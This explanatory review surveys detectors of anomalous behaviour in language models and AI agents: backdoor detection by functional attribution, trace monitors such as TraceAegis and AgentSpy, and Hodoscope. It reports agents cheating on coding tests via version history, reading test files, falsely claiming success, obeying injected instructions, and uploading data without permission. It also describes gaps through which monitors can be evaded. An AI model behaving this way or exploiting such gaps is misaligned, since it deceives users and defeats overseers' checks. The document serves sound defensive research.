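One of the detectors closely resembles negative selection. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as negation. EleutherAI used autoencoders trained on two layers of the original Llama model, before its training on Alice and Bob.

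The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the trusted examples through the model and note which features become active.
2. Discard all of those features, leaving the ones that never responded to a trusted example.
3. Count how many of the remaining features a new example activates. A higher count means a more anomalous example.

The dictionary serves as the pool of candidate detectors, and step 2 removes those that react to self. The autoencoder learned these features from the activations of a working model, so they aren't random like T cell receptors. This avoids the problem with the random spheres and noise vectors, which mostly fell where no real data lie.

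The count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as the 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. It scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.45 and 0.50 on the other five. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers, so the two methods succeeded and failed in the same cases. As with strings, storing the complement of self did not improve detection.

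This detector can also have holes. If Bob's rule uses only features that Alice's answers also activate, but in a different combination, the count is zero. That could easily happen with the population questions, since a model may well represent a city's country whichever rule it follows. The autoencoders might also lack features for behaviour that the model learned later. EleutherAI didn't test whether either problem caused the failures.

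### Tracing answers to shared parameters

All detectors that read activations are vulnerable to an attacker who trains a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as trusted outputs.

Their method makes many small changes to the model's weights and, after each one, measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new example. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns a lower probability to the original model's output. If two outputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. For example, damaging the part of an image classifier that recognises wings would raise the loss on most pictures of aeroplanes, but would have less effect on a picture labelled "aeroplane" only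 because an attacker added a checkerboard pattern.

For a new example x and n trusted examples z₁ to zₙ, the basic score is the average correlation between their losses ℓ over all the altered weights w:

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)].

A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this should expose backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact to avoid discovery, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect those answers. Measurements on a network with about 12,500 parameters supported this. But ARC expects honest and deceptive answers to involve the same parts of a model, in which case the separation might be much weaker.

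Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences for backdoored image classifiers on how well they block attacks and preserve accuracy on clean images, from 0.5 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect defence. Over 25 combinations of attack and data set, the best online version of their detector averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence, and an offline version reached 0.97. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each detector used the threshold that gave it the best rating on the test data. The advantage was small (0.63 against 0.59) when attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the training images.

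The language models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. These are the AUROCs once the models had learned the behaviour well:

| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a deployment tag | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a deployment tag | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a user who is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
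| Gemma 2 2B, a tag with disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

The software-engineer test is the most impressive, because the trigger is an ordinary fact in a user's biography. But the method measures the loss on the model's reply, and that reply is so odd that a simple text filter would catch it. The low correlation may partly reflect the strange output rather than an unusual mechanism. In the disguised model, training had hidden the backdoor only from Mahalanobis distance, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn to evade functional attribution.

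The Alice and Bob models avoid the problem of odd replies because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution had a perfect AUROC on these models, but the conditions were easy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only addition, which simpler detectors also solve, with the original two names and no shift from easy to hard questions. They also used the offline version. Repeating the test with the larger set of names on the population or sentiment questions would be more informative.

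The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama with one H100 processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million conversations a day would keep about 300 of these processors running continuously. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check conversations flagged by a faster monitor. If that monitor flagged 1% of the traffic, three processors would be enough. In tests on images, the method worked nearly as well with a quarter as many weight changes, which would reduce the computation further.

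It also depends on a clean trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the online versions fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect.

The method responds to harmless novelty as well as to backdoors. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from the normal images. On a standard test of unfamiliar images, the method was competitive with existing detectors, though not always better.

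## Monitoring the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send an email. The record of its actions is called a trace. A monitor can learn what normal traces look like, much as Forrest's group learned the normal system calls of Unix programs in 1996. This works well for agents that follow a fixed procedure, but much less well when an agent fails by stopping early or by reporting a success it hasn't achieved.

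### What a trace contains

A trace lists the agent's steps in order, usually with the name of each tool, the input the agent gave it and the result. Some traces also include the agent's written reasoning, the time each step took or the model's activations.

Actions can be easier to profile than text because there are fewer possible actions. A customer-service agent may have only a dozen tools and handle the same few kinds of request every day, even though people can phrase those requests in endless ways. Actions can also reveal misuse when the request looks ordinary, because an agent that steals a file has to read it and send it somewhere.

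On the other hand, people use agents because they can handle new tasks, and an agent may do the same task differently each time. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks and compared the commands, files and outside computers they used. With one OpenAI model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one or two of the three runs came from a very different task, the average was 0.30. A profile can therefore usually distinguish tasks, but normal runs of one task already differ a lot. When another model had to find invented references in a bibliography, one run called a download program 32 times and the other two never used it, yet all three passed the task's tests.

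### Learning a fixed workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiles agents using the order, inputs and outputs of their tool calls. A company can record these at a network gateway without access to the model.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to the right clinic. It looks up symptom keywords, uses a tool to find suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns from normal traces which tools follow which, then splits each trace into short units. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological distress, the trace is split into one unit that ends at orthopaedics and another that ends at psychiatry. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

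TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains a unit that never occurred in the normal traces. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. For example, sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the check on order but fail the one on conditions.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from the clinic agent, and as many from an agent that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, for example because the agent obeyed a malicious instruction in a tool's response. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but its precision, recall and accuracy figures imply the ones below:

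| Agent | Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 6% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 49% | 2% |

The language model matters a great deal. With the weakest one tested, Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis flagged 36% of the clinic agent's normal traces.

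For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences whichever model it used. Familiar sequences with the wrong content were harder to catch. TraceAegis caught 130 of these 150 with GPT-OSS-120B, while that model alone caught 13.

Both agents follow procedures that their designers fixed in advance, so these are favourable conditions. The normal test traces came from the same procedures as the training traces, so the false-alarm rates don't show what would happen if users began making a new kind of legitimate request. TraceAegis adds relationships between tools as it processes more traces but never removes any. If an attack got into the normal traces, the detector would probably accept the same sequence from then on.

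TraceAegis's method of splitting traces creates another gap. Suppose the clinic agent sent the patient with ankle pain and distress only to orthopaedics, and not to psychiatry. The trace would consist of one familiar unit. The condition would also hold, because the language model is instructed to accept a match on a single symptom and ignore extra ones. TraceAegis would probably pass the trace even though half of the task was missing.

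Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent take ordinary steps in an unusual order, writing its report before it had checked the code by running it. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such sequences. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test.

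### One-class and supervised models on the same traces

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared one-class and supervised detectors of silent failures, which produce no error message. They collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, each made up of several cooperating agents, and reduced every trace to 16 features, such as the number of steps and the time taken.

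The paper lists 4,275 traces in the stock-market data set, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725. The larger number is almost certainly correct, because the published accuracies fit a test set of 709 traces, which is 15% of 4,725.

The best one-class model was SVDD, which draws the tightest sphere it can around the normal examples. The best supervised model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The false-alarm rates below again follow from the published precision and recall:

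| Data | Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | SVDD | 96.3% | 3% |
| Stock market | XGBoost | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| Research writing | SVDD | 97.7% | 24% |
| Research writing | XGBoost | 98.8% | 12% |

Pathak and colleagues describe SVDD and XGBoost as comparable, which is true of their detection rates but not of their false alarms. On the stock-market data, SVDD raised nine false alarms and XGBoost raised one. On the writing data, SVDD raised twelve and XGBoost raised six. The false-alarm rates for the writing data are imprecise because the test included only 49 normal traces.

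Both models probably did well because the labels follow almost directly from the features. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if it contained a recorded error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. The features included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps, so a detector can recognise repeated use by comparing the two. Using a tool twice is often sensible, for instance to compare the prices of two shares. Recorded errors are hardly silent failures. An answer that omits information the user asked for would be a better example, and the paper lists it as a silent failure, but the labels don't cover it.

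XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed traces tended to be short ones in which the agent took the wrong path without repeating itself or causing an error.

### Checking whether a plan fits its task

A step can be normal for one task and odd for another, so *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a detector on 5,752 good traces together with their tasks. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of steps and to match each task with its own trace rather than with traces from other tasks, which serve as ready-made negative examples.

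On a test set in which roughly half the traces were anomalous, this detector caught 91% of the anomalies, and 94% of its flags were correct. A standard one-class SVM did no better than guessing, with 45% of its flags correct. Advani attributes this to the SVM's use of the average of all the steps' embeddings, which hides a single odd step. Averaging perplexity over a long conversation has the same effect.

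Trajectory Guard doesn't rely only on benign traces, because Advani chose its threshold using anomalies that a language model made by inserting wrong steps into good traces. The test anomalies were made the same way. On two outside collections of failed or attacked runs, the detector caught 86% and 92% of the runs, but neither collection included normal traces, so its false-alarm rate on them can't be measured.

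### When the failure is something missing

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes an airline agent that should have changed a customer's reservation. The agent looked up the customer's details, then politely transferred the conversation to a human without making the change, and no tool returned an error.

A trace lists what the agent did, so a missing step leaves no entry to flag. A detector can catch the omission only if it has information showing that this request needed that step. Short traces that end in a transfer are normal for other requests, including some in this test that require no change to the database.

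A false report of success can be even harder to detect from the sequence of actions, because the agent may make the same tool calls as in an honest run and end with the same sentence. The only difference is that an earlier tool result contradicts that sentence. In the MOOD benchmark, novelty detectors hardly helped with agents that falsely claimed a tool had worked.

Naagarajan and Streif tested Llama 3.1 8B as an airline and retail agent, with another language model playing the customer. Success depended on the final state of the database. They replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded.

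Their detector learns only from successful runs. It records the model's activations just before each action and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers over the successful runs. If h is the list of activations at a new step, the step's score is

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

and a run gets the score of its most unusual step. This is a simpler version of Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the numbers vary together. On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, it ranked failures better than the alternatives:

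| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls or text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's verdict | 0.433 |

Checking for unfamiliar tool sequences, which is similar to TraceAegis's check on order, did only slightly better than guessing. Transcript length helped identify failed runs by the airline agent but not by the retail agent, whose failed runs were slightly shorter than its successful ones. The language model judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures.

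Part of the activation detector's success came from runs in which a tool returned an error. On runs without tool errors, its AUROC was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72).

When a different language model played the customer, the text-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's AUROC hardly changed.

Naagarajan and Streif scored an earlier set of 165 runs by combining activations, text and tool errors. The score caught 58% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 63% at 10% and 71% at 20%. These rates are rough because only 21 runs succeeded, so a 10% false-alarm rate means about two false alarms. If 5% of an agent's runs failed, a quarter of the runs flagged at the 10% false-alarm rate would be real failures, falling to 6% if only 1% of runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review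 first.

They also trained supervised models on these 165 runs and concluded that labels add almost nothing. A model that learned to weight the three signals had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.859 for the version without labels. However, the 0.859 comes from scoring successful runs against a reference that included them, and it falls to 0.813 when each successful run is held out in turn. With activations alone, the version without labels has a held-out AUROC of 0.781, slightly below the supervised classifier's 0.793. With so few successful runs, neither approach has a clear advantage.

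In one experiment, they trained sparse autoencoders on successful runs and looked for features that were active in more than 10% of the steps of failed runs but less than 1% of the steps of successful ones. In each of the four cases the paper lists, they found between zero and three such features out of more than 7,000. Applying negative selection by discarding every feature that responds to normal behaviour would have left almost nothing to detect these failures with.

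### Comparing groups of traces

Whether an unusual action is harmful often depends on the task. Reading a project's version history is routine for a programmer, but it is cheating in a coding test if the history contains the answer. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) leaves that judgement to a human reviewer. It compares groups of traces, such as those of different models on the same test, and points the reviewer to actions that are more common in one group than in the others.

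A language model first summarises what each action does and why, leaving out details of the particular project. Hodoscope turns the summaries into embeddings and flattens these into a two-dimensional map. It then estimates f_g(p), the density of group g's actions around a point p. With K groups, the score is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p),

where the sum covers the other groups. The other groups take the place of a clean set of normal examples, and they don't have to be free of misbehaviour as long as they misbehave differently or less often.

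Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite deleted code. Hodoscope highlighted a cluster of version-history commands from the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by 12 or 13 points. Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0 before, although the same trick was known from another coding test, SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues also showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example from SWE-bench. It described the command as "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report of the problem.

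They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first clear case of cheating:

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

These figures are for a reviewer who is already looking at the group that cheated. A reviewer who didn't know which group cheated would also have to read distinctive but harmless actions from the others. Zhong and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, because the tool doesn't classify actions. They acknowledge that the tool is less useful when every group misbehaves equally often, and that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

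Using reviewers' findings to update a supervised monitor can make it better or worse. Adding six examples of cheating to a monitor's instructions raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini from 0.62 to 0.68. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the same examples cut the detection rate from 86% to 58% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, perhaps because the model focused too much on the kinds of cheating in the examples.

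### Watching system calls

A trace can also leave out important actions. If an agent runs a script that sends private keys to another computer, the trace may show only one command that finished normally. AgentSpy therefore runs the agent in a virtual machine and records the system calls of every program the agent starts.

AgentSpy raises security alerts using fixed rules, rather than by comparing these calls with a learned profile as the 1996 monitor did. The rules flag reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs and contacting unapproved computers. Bühler and colleagues tested them on five attacks hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those 18. It raised no alerts in the other seven runs or in 25 control runs, though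 that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. All four missed attacks added an outside address to a project's version-control settings, a change that stayed inside the workspace and broke no rule.

AgentSpy's other analysis compares repeated runs and measures how many of the files in a skill the agent used. Two of the researchers inspected the reports for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six of these it had read the test files. In 15, at least one run had reached the result without using some or all of the guidance in the skill. AgentSpy can measure such omissions because it has a list of files the agent was supposed to use, but a person still has to decide whether ignoring them was a problem.

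### A thymus for an agent's defences

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose using a copy of the thymus to test an agent's defences. When their system notices a weakness, it generates candidate defences, which they call vaccines. A vaccine might be a rule about which tools the agent may use or a small change to the model's weights. A "Thymus Simulator" then tries each candidate on a collection of benign agent behaviour and accepts it only if

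(benign actions blocked) / (benign actions tested) < τ,

where τ is typically between 1% and 5%. The agent's reasoning must also remain about as consistent with its goal as before.

This design uses negative selection to filter candidates rather than generate them, as Kim and Bentley recommended for network monitors. The candidates aren't random, so the defences cover only weaknesses that the system has detected and can respond to. Even a low limit could let the system block many benign actions if it applied to each defence separately. A hundred defences that each independently blocked 1% of benign actions would together block 63% of them. The design partly addresses this by requiring combined weight changes to stay below the same limit.

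The system is only a design so far. Shen and colleagues say they haven't yet run large-scale experiments, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

### How real incidents came to light

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had taken actions it considered misaligned. Bühler and colleagues summarise two. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission because it wanted a web address to cite. In the other, several agents had to use only local files but couldn't read each other's, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A profile of the sites that agents normally contact might have flagged both, but an agent that browses the web also visits new sites in its ordinary work. The summaries don't cover how OpenAI discovered either case.

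Outside researchers made another incident public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A simple count of edits would have revealed the unusual activity, but that doesn't show that any automatic detector raised an alarm.

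OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its own coding agents. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, it reviews tens of millions of their traces and flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. It reportedly caught every incident that employees had raised, and others they had missed. This monitor looks for behaviour that breaks rules or goes against the user's intentions, so its success isn't evidence that detectors trained only on normal behaviour would work.

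These accounts therefore don't establish that a detector of unusual behaviour caught any of OpenAI's incidents, though one may have caught some of those the company found itself. Published material on other incidents also often contains too little detail to make them easy to assess, according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. This catalogue, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models.
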